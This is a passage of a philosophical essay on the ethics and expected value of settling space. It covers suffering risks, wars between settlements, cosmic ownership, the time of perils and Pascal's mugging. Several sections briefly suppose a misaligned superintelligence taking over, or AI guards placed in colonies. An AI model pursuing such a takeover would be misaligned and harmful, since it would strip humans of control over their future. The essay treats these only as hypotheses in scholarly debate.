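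This is a fairly good argument about farm animals, but it is weaker for digital minds. People can tell when a pig is suffering, but nobody knows which programs feel anything, if any do. A civilisation could run trillions of suffering programs without knowing that they suffer. It might also know and carry on, as many people do who know how farms treat animals.

Another reply is that surviving gives people the option to stop settlement later if it turns out badly. Tomasik objects that this assumes future people will do the right thing. He thinks that if they discovered a huge amount of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, named after Ursula Le Guin's story of a happy city that depends on one child's misery, argues that nobody can reduce the probability of a dystopia to zero.

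A takeover by a misaligned AI might not prevent the suffering either. A machine that wanted only paperclips would need to do science, which might include experiments on creatures that can feel. It would also need many intelligent robots to run its factories and mines.

Tomasik also considers whether humans should expand to keep out crueller aliens. Suppose that expansion by aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and expansion under human values half a unit. Suppose too that expansion from Earth has a 50% chance of no longer following human values, in which case it would be as bad as an alien one. It would then cause 0.75 units on average, so it would reduce suffering only if aliens had more than a 75% chance of settling the same region in our absence. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident, although Hanson's model of expanding aliens would support a higher figure than most.

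Despite all this, Tomasik does not recommend trying to stop expansion. He thinks that somebody will go ahead anyway, and that the people who develop the technology will hold most of the power. He would accept expansion in exchange for strong safeguards, such as promises not to spread wildlife or run simulations that contain suffering. This seems sensible even for someone who puts the chance of a bad outcome higher than he does, as long as the developers can make lasting promises.

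### Would the settlements fight?

Even people who wanted everyone to be happy might fail to keep the peace. Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018, and in a *Nautilus* summary the same year, that nobody could prevent catastrophic wars between space settlements. The argument draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler live in constant fear of one another. He believed that only a power strong enough to restrain everyone, which he called Leviathan, could end that fear.

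Torres expects settlers on different worlds to evolve in different directions, redesign their bodies and brains, and develop their own languages and religions. Eventually they might not understand one another's motives, or even be sure that the others were conscious. Each society would then arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would think it was planning to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

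Distance would make a common government almost useless. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, a fairly close star, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold together only if messages cross its territory in about three months and armies in about six. Mars is well within those limits, but even the nearest star is far outside them.

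The threat of retaliation might not prevent attacks either. Torres points out that a victim would have to survive the first strike and identify its attacker among perhaps billions of species. If weapons were powerful enough, a settlement might attack a peaceful neighbour because the neighbour might one day attack it.

Torres concludes that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, and so stay home for as long as possible. Bostrom had counted trillions of lives lost with each second of delay, but Torres calls each second of delay "immensely desirable", as John Danaher reports in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

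Danaher objects that this shows only that nobody can rule out a terrible war. If we had to avoid everything that might conceivably end in disaster, we could do very little. He also thinks isolation would make war less likely, because colonies 200 light years apart would share no resources and have little reason to care about each other. That seems right for wars over resources, but it is less convincing for wars that start from fear, unless defending a star is much easier than attacking one.

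### Deudney's case for staying on Earth

The political scientist Daniel Deudney worries about dangers within our own solar system. In his book *Dark Skies* (2020), he supports using satellites to monitor treaties and spacecraft to protect the Earth from asteroids. But he wants people to hold off on building colonies on Mars and the asteroids, or large structures in space, for at least several centuries. Crawford (2022) explains in a review of the book that Deudney fears colonists might steer an asteroid into the Earth or evolve into a species that wipes us out.

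Deudney also fears what colonies would do to politics on Earth. A world government with no outside enemies would not need to build up its military power. Other inhabited worlds would be rivals, and the government might become a tyranny to resist them.

Crawford agrees that if nobody can keep order in space, a deliberate asteroid strike is probably a greater danger over the next few centuries than a natural one. But he thinks colonies could join a federal world government from the start. Messages now cross the solar system much faster than they crossed the thirteen American states in 1787. He also worries that people who wait several centuries may miss their only chance to leave. His federation might work well for Mars, but it doesn't solve the problem of governing colonies around other stars.

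A critic in The Space Review objects that Deudney's theories are based on conditions on the Earth's surface, where France and Germany always share a border, while the distance between Earth and Mars varies more than sevenfold. This difference justifies revising the theories, but it gives little reason to expect peace.

A more serious gap is that Deudney says little about AI or digital people, according to Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*. He does argue that colonies would make AI more dangerous, because Earth could not stop them from building hostile AI. But if superintelligence arrives before large colonies exist, whoever controls it may decide whether they are ever built. Fenwick adds that Deudney hardly discusses how much force it would take to keep everyone on Earth.

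### Ćirković's reply to Torres

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) calls Torres's paper the best recent argument against settling space but disagrees with almost all of it.

Ćirković first argues that aggression, defence of territory and favouritism towards one's own kind come from natural selection, so beings who have left biological evolution behind should lose them. His example is the uploaded minds in a Greg Egan novel, who can copy themselves easily, have no genes to pass on, and spread through a galaxy with plenty of room for everyone. He leaves it to Torres to show that something else would make such beings fight.

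This addresses conflict driven by aggression better than conflict driven by fear. The security dilemma requires only that each side wants to survive, and survival would help with almost any goal. Moravec's argument also suggests that selection would continue among machines, favoring those that seized more matter.

Ćirković himself appeals to competition elsewhere in the paper, arguing that machines with absurd goals would be rare because a machine with the goal of building spaceships would easily beat one with the goal of making paperclips. This argument is hard to reconcile with a future in which nobody competes. A clever paperclip maximiser would also build spaceships to get more metal.

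He calculates that a weapon would need about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules to scatter the stars of the Milky Way, as much as would be released by converting more than 3,000 stars like the sun entirely into energy. Even then, the destruction would take tens of millions of years, giving the victims time to prepare. He concludes that a weapon able to destroy a galaxy is fantasy. But an attacker who wanted to kill everyone in a galaxy would not need to scatter its stars.

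He also thinks ordinary interstellar war would be impractical. Attackers would be far from home, while defenders would have better information and shorter supply lines and could destroy anything worth stealing. Nobody would have to fight for resources when billions of other stars were undefended. Fanatics could spread their beliefs far more easily by radio, and he notes that religions today rely on televangelists more than on crusades. These arguments make wars of plunder or conversion unlikely, but they do less to rule out an attack by someone who only wants to remove a threat.

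Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system. Delays of years or decades between nearby stars would be comparable to those that ancient empires coped with, at least if people lived much longer. He concedes that delays of thousands or millions of years would cause some of the problems Torres describes, and argues that shorter ones would not. This is a good defence of a colony on Mars, but the case for the cosmic endowment depends on the longest distances.

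Ćirković's moral objection is that Torres's reasoning would justify repression on Earth. If differences between people inevitably lead to war, they are even more dangerous among people who live close together. Ćirković thinks the wars of religion, the Holocaust and the purges of Stalin and Mao came instead from attempts to impose uniformity. He regards losing the freedom to be different as comparable to death or worse. Torres could reply that people on Earth, unlike those in different galaxies, can share a government, but this makes a common ruler the solution, which Ćirković finds repugnant.

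Finally, if humans stay at home, an alien species may take the galaxies and fill them with its own values, and it might inflict more suffering than humans would. If Torres is right about weapons and war, Earth would also be an easy target. In Nautilus, Torres assumes that no other species can expand, but Ćirković thinks it would be strange to stake humanity's future on that assumption.

Torres and Ćirković disagree partly about timing. Torres accepts that humanity must leave the Earth eventually, because the sun will make it uninhabitable in about a billion years. Ćirković thinks natural disasters would probably wipe us out long before then. He cites the traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a one in 100 million chance per year of causing human extinction. At that rate, waiting a thousand years would carry a risk of about one in 100,000, so even by his own figure humanity could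 delay for a fairly long time.

### Dangers that grow with each settlement

A newer argument for caution is that one reckless or suicidal settlement might kill everyone within reach, even if people did not hate one another. Physicists have speculated that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, an extremely powerful device might tip a small region into a more stable one, and a bubble of destruction would spread from there at nearly the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. Ćirković regards this as pure speculation.

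Suppose that each settled star system has a probability p of causing such a disaster in any century. With N independent systems, the chance of at least one disaster in t centuries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N · t)

If p were one in a trillion and people had settled 100 billion systems, the risk would be almost 10% a century, or about 50% over 700 years. Spreading out protects civilisation against disasters that destroy one planet, but it also multiplies the number of people who could destroy everything.

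The result depends on such disasters being physically possible. If they aren't, p is zero and the number of settlements makes no difference. The formula also treats each settlement as independent, which would be wrong if copies of the same careful AI ran all of them.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes something close to that. Every probe would carry a superintelligence that stayed more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would prevent a short list of acts, such as seizing other people's stars, building weapons that could destroy the universe, and creating enormous suffering, and it would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise the colonists could live as they liked. This is a reasonable answer to Torres, because a superintelligence in every star system would not have to wait for orders from a distant capital.

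The plan has drawbacks. Whoever wrote the list of forbidden acts might fix the law for billions of years. If every colony used the same design, a single flaw could endanger them all at once, but using many designs would make it more likely that one of them was faulty. The guards would also have to watch people closely. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the list. The plan also requires people to know how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what they intended, and to write the rules before the first probes leave.

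### Microbes, sacred places and untouched worlds

Galaxies that look empty may already have inhabitants. If those inhabitants can feel, their interests count for the same reasons ours do. Gottlieb allows that a species with no concept of itself might count for less than humans, but he does not accept that settlers could ignore it.

Whether settlers may destroy microbes is a harder question. Gottlieb thinks that only a conscious being can be better or worse off, so destroying microbes would not harm them, though it might still destroy something valuable. A second origin of life would be one of the most important discoveries in science, and the philosopher Ian Stoner argues that we have a reason not to disturb objects of scientific value. Gottlieb replies that reducing the risk of human extinction outweighs this. That would justify contaminating Mars to save humanity, but hardly taking apart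 every planet with microbes in four billion galaxies, since nobody needs that many to survive.

Some people value untouched places for their own sake. If they want only some wilderness to remain, a compromise is possible. Leaving 1% of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies alone would preserve 200 million of them while giving up only 1% of the resources. This would not help people who care about a particular place, because protecting somewhere else would not address their objection. The Prindle Institute (2024) gives the example of the Navajo, who strongly oppose leaving human remains on the Moon.

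### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024) suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that we may also owe something to far more powerful beings. He uses "cosmic host" for whoever's preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced alien civilisations, people running our world as a simulation, superintelligences in other universes, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

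Members of the host might follow shared norms even if they could never meet, because each could predict how the others would act and adjust its own behaviour. Bostrom thinks we would have reason to respect such norms, just as a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment should respect the other passengers' wish to keep the window open. He therefore thinks we should build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", modest, cooperative and willing to use only the share of resources that the norms allow. It might have to leave many galaxies alone, or use them for purposes that humans did not choose.

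Nobody knows what the norms are. Bostrom admits that there may be none if the members of the host are in conflict. They might also have norms that we would find appalling, and power alone does not make anyone a moral authority. He answers that a superintelligence could work out the norms much better than we can. But people would have to decide in advance how far it should defer to beings it had never met, and if they decided wrongly, they could lose control of their own future.

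A weaker version of the proposal is easier to accept. An AI that needs only a modest share of resources to satisfy its goals is less likely to come into conflict with anyone, whether or not there is a host. Bostrom thinks human values are like this, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

### Who would decide, and who would own the stars

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It forbids countries to claim the Moon, planets or any other part of space as territory, and says they should explore and use space for the benefit of all. *Influencing United Nations space governance* explains that the treaty also makes countries responsible for authorising and supervising private companies. But the treaty does not clearly settle who owns what a company digs up. The Stimson Center, a think tank, reports that in 2015 the United States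 gave its businesses the right to extract resources in space, and that other governments have passed similar laws.

Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) argues for defending the Outer Space Treaty because it makes space a commons, which companies and wealthy countries are now trying to divide up. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan are more pessimistic, arguing in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* (2026) that the institutions of the Cold War no longer work. In any case, the treaty's drafters were not thinking about a machine that could dismantle Mercury, and the treaty has no enforcement body to stop one.

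This matters because the first to arrive might take nearly everything. Armstrong and Sandberg's design takes 31 years to dismantle Mercury and launches most of its mass in the last four. A rival who worked at the same pace but started five years later would have launched less than half as much as the leader by the time the planet ran out. One participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks whoever starts the first Dyson swarm would probably gain a decisive advantage. Another suspects the contest would end sooner, because AI could make one group's economy outgrow all the others before anyone went to space.

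If people agreed to share instead, there would be plenty for everyone. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. Ten billion people could each have 100 billion stars, or about two galaxies.

Equal shares might not stay equal if people can sell them. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* compares sellable claims to the vouchers that Russians received for state companies in the 1990s. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled most of the economy. The forum post proposes banning people from selling their shares of space, much as the law bans them from selling their organs. It also suggests giving out only the nearest thousand light years now and leaving the rest for later generations to allocate. This would give people time to correct mistakes, but somebody would have to stop impatient people from launching probes in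 the meantime. If each new person received a share, people might make copies of themselves to claim more, so the rules would have to count a person and their copies as one.

All of this assumes that property survives. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that it probably would not survive the arrival of superintelligence. A commenter replies that governments with obedient AI advisers could keep much of the present system. That is plausible if the AI is obedient, but otherwise legal ownership of a galaxy would be worthless.

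Even an equal division would not satisfy everyone with a claim. It leaves out animals, aliens and people not yet born, and it may leave out digital minds. It also gives owners a lot of freedom to do harm. If one person in a million wanted to use their share for cruelty, those 10,000 people would own 20,000 galaxies. Someone who thinks nobody should settle the stars could keep their own two galaxies empty but would have no say over the rest.

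## Do the probabilities support the argument?

Someone who is sure that settled galaxies would contain mostly good lives must still multiply the value of those lives by the chance that we settle the galaxies, and by the far smaller amount anyone can change that chance. Bostrom treats a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk as worth 1% of everything the galaxies could ever hold. That is correct only if a civilisation that survives the present danger will probably survive the later ones too.

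### What one safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad considers what follows if later centuries are as dangerous as this one. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he uses a model that he takes from Ord. Every century of civilisation has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the future is worth

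v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth (f = 10%), from 20% to 18%, and leave the later risks as they were. A civilisation that survives this century gets the century's value, v, plus a future worth 4v. The chance of getting this 5v rises from 80% to 82%, which raises the expected value from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of a tenth of a century's value.

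In general, the chance of survival rises by f × r and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is f × v, whatever the risk is. If r were only 0.1%, the future would be worth 999v, but cutting the risk by a tenth would add only one in 10,000 to the chance of survival, so the gain would again be 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain no more than v.

Cutting existential risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. This is a problem for people who think that the risk is high and that reducing it is therefore astronomically important. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005v if it is 20%, because the future it protects is much shorter.

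A century in which people had settled many stars would presumably be worth more than this one, so Thorstad repeats the calculation with the value of a century growing over time. The last column of the table corresponds to a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a fixed speed.

| Risk per century | Value stays constant | Grows with time | Grows with time squared | Grows with time cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
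| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |

Growth makes a tenth off this century's risk worth much more, but mainly for people who think that the risk is low.

Value might also grow much faster than this. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that an expanding civilisation would grow extremely quickly and then level off, and that this century may be worth less than a billionth of a later one. On Bostrom's figures, one star could support 10²⁵ simulated people, about 10¹⁵ times today's population. If that many people existed two centuries from now and the risk stayed at 20% forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 60 trillion v. Thorstad replied that he had not explicitly considered this kind of growth. This seems a serious gap in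 his argument, at least for anyone who thinks simulated people would be conscious.

But it restores the value of only one star, not of the galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so reaching it would take at least 25,000 centuries. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of a civilisation lasting that long is about one in 10²⁴⁰⁰. At 0.01%, it is about 8%. A civilisation would need to keep its risk to about one in ten million per century to have even a one-in-three chance of lasting until its ships reached a galaxy a billion light years away.

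### Will the danger pass?

Many people who worry about existential risk expect it to be high for a while and then very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries. Apart from a small term that never exceeds f × v, cutting this century's risk then gains

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

where S is the value of the future once it is safe. The table gives the total gain from cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

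| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The danger therefore has to fall to a very low level soon. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

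He doubts that the danger will end in this way. People think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and later technology will be more powerful still. A world government seems unlikely to reduce the risk enough, though some hope that humanity would grow wiser by acting as one. China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either does. It might therefore care up to seven times as much about extinction, but the risk has to fall by a factor of thousands.

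Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology, and that safety research can create dangers of its own. For example, a machine that deflects asteroids could also aim one at the Earth. Countries also tend to leave global safety to one another.

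Settling space would help against natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk from these at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take over the Earth and then be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Living many light years apart might protect people from one another's mistakes, but he expects spreading that far to take many millennia.

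In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, probes could be on their way to millions of galaxies within a few decades of the first solar panels on Mercury, and a probe in flight could continue even if everyone at home died. This could shorten the dangerous period considerably. The design would not help if a superintelligence killed everyone before the launch, since the superintelligence could then launch its own probes.

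That leaves aligned AI, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Two of his seven reasons are that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. A commenter on Thorstad's post adds that AI may be a danger people face only once, because if the first superintelligence doesn't destroy us, any later one will have to deal with a rival that had a head start.

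This is probably the best reason to expect a time of perils, and it fits AI much better than it fits pandemics or nuclear war. It assumes that the first superintelligence stays both aligned and powerful, and nobody has shown how to ensure that. But the conclusion holds even if this outcome is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in a billion per century after two dangerous centuries. Cutting today's 20% risk by a tenth is then worth about 160,000v, even if the other 99% adds nothing. To avoid this result, Thorstad would have to be extremely confident that lasting safety is unattainable.

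Uncertainty about the risk supports the argument only if it includes a chance that the risk will change over time. Another commenter on his post points out that a civilisation still alive after 79 centuries was probably never in much danger, so we should expect lower risk the longer people survive. Suppose we give equal odds to a constant risk of 20% and a constant risk of 0.1%. After twenty centuries of survival, the lower figure would be about 99% likely. But although the expected future is longer when the risk is lower, there is also less risk to remove, so cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v in both cases, and so on average.

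### Which way to push

All these calculations assume that people know which actions reduce the risk. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. This seems right, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost everything people do affects who is born later, and the effects spread for as long as there are people. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we seem to have no idea which acts are right. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

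In a 2016 paper, Greaves argues that part of it has an easy answer. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and there is no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities cancel out when we calculate expected value. Cases are harder when we have particular reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria affects population growth, which may be good or bad for later generations.

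Work on AI may also backfire. Research on controlling AI may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also make AI more useful, attract investment and leave less time to prepare. Slowing down a careful company may let a careless one take the lead. If Tomasik is right about what settled galaxies would contain, even preventing extinction might do more harm than good.

Larger stakes do not settle whether an uncertain effect is good or bad. Suppose the most anyone can say about a project is that it changes the chance of a good future by between −1 and +2 in a million. With 10³⁵ lives at stake, its expected effect lies between losing 10²⁹ lives and gaining twice that many. Someone whose best guess is +0.5 in a million would conclude that the project is enormously valuable, but someone who thinks the evidence does not support any single number could not say whether to expect a gain or a loss. Raising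 the total to 10⁵⁸ lives would only widen the range.

One reply is that AI may make some long-run effects unusually easy to foresee. MacAskill's case for value lock-in supports this. The newsletter Future Matters describes similar work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, who think human-level AI would make highly stable, long-lived institutions possible for the first time.

This helps in judging how long an effect lasts, but less in judging whether it is good. Stopping a sadistic dictator from controlling the first superintelligence seems fairly sure to improve the future. It is much harder to tell whether a particular export control or research grant makes such a dictator more or less likely, and a mistake does more harm if its effects are locked in.

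### Influence that fades

Long-range forecasting has a poor record. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions falls to only somewhat better than chance within about five years. Tarsney asks how quickly our influence on the future can fade before helping people now becomes the better choice.

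Tarsney's example is a grant of $1 million. It would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life if spent on public health in poor countries. It could instead go towards preventing human extinction. He supposes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. The grant buys about 20,000 of the roughly 10¹⁶ hours of work in that effort, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this estimate is far too low, but uses it to test whether the case for the future still holds.

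After the first thousand years, "nullifying events" can make the grant irrelevant. A later disaster might kill everyone anyway, or another species might have replaced us if we had died out. If such events happen at a rate of r a year, the chance that the grant still matters after t years is e^(−rt). Tarsney multiplies this chance by the value of civilisation at each moment and adds up the results. In one version, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million living around each star, and in the other they never leave the solar system. The table shows how many times as much good the grant does as the health programme.

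| Nullifying events per year | If people settle space | If they stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If humanity settles space, preventing extinction is the better choice as long as nullifying events are rarer than about one in 7,400 years, or 1.3% a century. Without settlement, they must be rarer than one in 80 million years for that to hold. Tarsney assumes a constant rate partly because most of the dangers that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so new dangers may replace any we deal with.

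The table also gives a sense of how far away the value lies. At a rate of one event per 100,000 years, 99% of the benefit arrives within the first million years. People travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would by then have gone 100,000 light years, which is still inside the Milky Way. At one event per million years, they would have gone less than a quarter of the way to Andromeda by the time 99% of the benefit had arrived. Tarsney suggests that we should perhaps be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions. Faster ships would change the distances, but on these figures someone could have an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction without considering other galaxies.

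Nobody knows the true rate of nullifying events, so Tarsney also calculates how small chances of a better future would affect the comparison. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people settle space and, if they do, one in a thousand that nullifying events are as rare as one in a million years. The grant then does at least 47 times as much good as the health programme. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers run vast numbers of simulated minds around each star raises that multiple to about 160 billion. One reviewer of the paper thought the chance of such minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers that overconfident, but accepts that his own figures are matters of judgement. He is uneasy about the result because nearly all of the grant's advantage comes from a combination of unlikely assumptions.

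### Pascal's mugging and the alternatives

Bostrom illustrated the worry in a 2009 story called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to come back the next day and use magic to give Pascal an enormous number of happy days. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small Pascal says the chance is, the mugger can promise enough days to make paying the better bet, so to be consistent, Pascal has to hand over his wallet.

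Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) describes someone who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund speculative research with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can outweigh any certain, ordinary good. Most people find this absurd and conclude that expected value must be wrong.

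It is hard to say what should replace it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. He then offers a hundred years, with 99.9% of the previous chance of working, and continues in the same way. Each trade looks very good. After 50,000 of them, her ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

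She could have avoided this in only two ways. She could have refused some trade, turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or she could have held that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a trade in this way timidity. They call accepting every trade recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.

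Timidity looks sensible in this story but worse in others. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to swap it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. But the first raffle can be improved in steps. In the first step, a win saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1% of the time, which is surely better. Each later step multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one, which is better still. After a thousand steps, the smaller number is zero, and the raffle has become a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, which the timid person refused.

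Timid views can also make our decisions depend on events we cannot affect, as an upper limit on value does. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could be trivial because of good things that happened long ago in remote galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt instead of remote galaxies.

Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't work either. We can divide any outcome into many slightly different versions, each with a probability below whatever threshold we choose. A 50% chance of ten happy years would then count for nothing, because each exact way of living those years is too unlikely to count. More careful versions of this rule ignore only the most extreme outcomes, but they are still timid.

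Fanaticism has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that on reckless views, any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, is better than any finite payoff. Someone who consistently held such a view would have little reason to think about galaxies, since even a remote chance of eternal bliss would far outweigh four billion of them. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism as the least bad option and points out that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. This is a fair reason to be less confident that we should refuse the mugger, but it hardly shows that we should give him the wallet.

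### Is an AI catastrophe so unlikely?

Few people who worry about an AI catastrophe consider it a remote possibility. Torres reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, and that Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. Someone who considers both figures far too high might still say 1%, and most people would take a 1% chance of dying seriously.

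The tiny number in the argument is the chance that one person changes the outcome. Tarsney's lower limit for $1 million is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, while an estimate by Benjamin Todd that he cites implies about 10⁻⁷, five million times as much. Even at the higher figure, a $1 million donation would almost certainly not affect the outcome.

Voters are in a similar position, and most people don't regard voting as fanatical. Small chances of preventing an AI catastrophe add up. If each of a million people could reduce a 10% risk by one in a hundred million, together they could reduce it to 9%, but they would lose that reduction if each of them ignored their own share. The chances of a payout from the mugger don't add up in this way, because even if everyone on Earth handed over their wallets, almost certainly nobody would get anything. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*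 that longtermism can survive even if people are right to discount very small probabilities.

A government that could cut the risk by a percentage point therefore faces an ordinary safety decision if it considers only the people alive now. Including the galaxies adds uncertainty. It might be 10% likely that machines can settle them, 1% likely that what we do now would still matter by then, and 10% likely that value adds up across galaxies. The product is one in 10,000. These figures are invented, but they would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude before the argument became a fanatical bet on a tiny probability. The charge of fanaticism is a better objection to an individual donor who passes over people in need because of what might happen in other galaxies.

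### An unlikely place to be

If the future holds 10³⁵ people, and the eight billion now alive can decide what happens to all of them, we are in an extraordinary position. A person picked at random from everyone who ever lives would have less than a one in 10²⁵ chance of being one of us, so perhaps we should suspect that we have made a mistake.

The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, makes this suspicion precise. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. One hypothesis is that there will only ever be 200 billion people, and another is that there will be 10³⁵. If I regard myself as a random member of the human race, my chance of having any particular place in the order of births is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 10³⁵ on the second. My being near the hundred-billionth place therefore favours the first hypothesis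 by a factor of 5 × 10²³. If I began by thinking the two equally likely, I should now give the second a chance of about one in 5 × 10²³. Multiplying that chance by 10³⁵ lives gives an expected 200 billion lives from the large future. The answer would be the same for 10⁵⁸ lives, because the size of the future cancels out, much as the risk does in Thorstad's model.

The main reply is that I might never have existed. A history with 10³⁵ people has more places for me to be born into than one with 200 billion, so the fact that I exist favours the large future by the same factor of 5 × 10²³. The two effects cancel, and I am back to even odds. Bostrom objects that this reasoning would let a philosopher declare, without making any observations, that any theory with a trillion times as many people in the universe is a trillion times as likely to be true. Philosophers have not settled the matter. But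 someone who thinks the reply has a 10% chance of being right keeps about a tenth of the original expected value, which is still enormous because the large future has 10³⁵ people.

Bostrom's simulation argument, also from 2003, casts doubt on our position in another way. A civilisation that used the resources of even one star for computing could simulate the whole mental history of humankind many times over. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none that do run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. If we are in a simulation, the galaxies we see may be little more than scenery, and whoever runs it could switch it off long before anyone reached those galaxies.

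Believers in a vast digital future have particular reason to suspect that they are simulated, because they already accept that computers can be conscious and that our descendants will have computing power to spare. They usually reply that they should act as though they were real, because their choices matter most if they are. Tomasik thinks this reply overlooks the effects of their simulated copies' choices. If there are a million simulated versions of me for every real one, and we all reason alike, then a decision to help the people around me helps a million times over, while a decision to protect the galaxies helps only once, through the real me. The advantage of working on the distant future would therefore shrink by a factor of about a million.

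The best answer is probably that the simulation argument does not conclude that we are simulated. Future people might have better uses for their computers, or might think it cruel to recreate a history with so many wars and plagues. Anyone who dismisses the argument because they doubt that a program can have experiences cannot count the 10⁵⁸ digital lives either.

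## Does the framing wrong people alive today?

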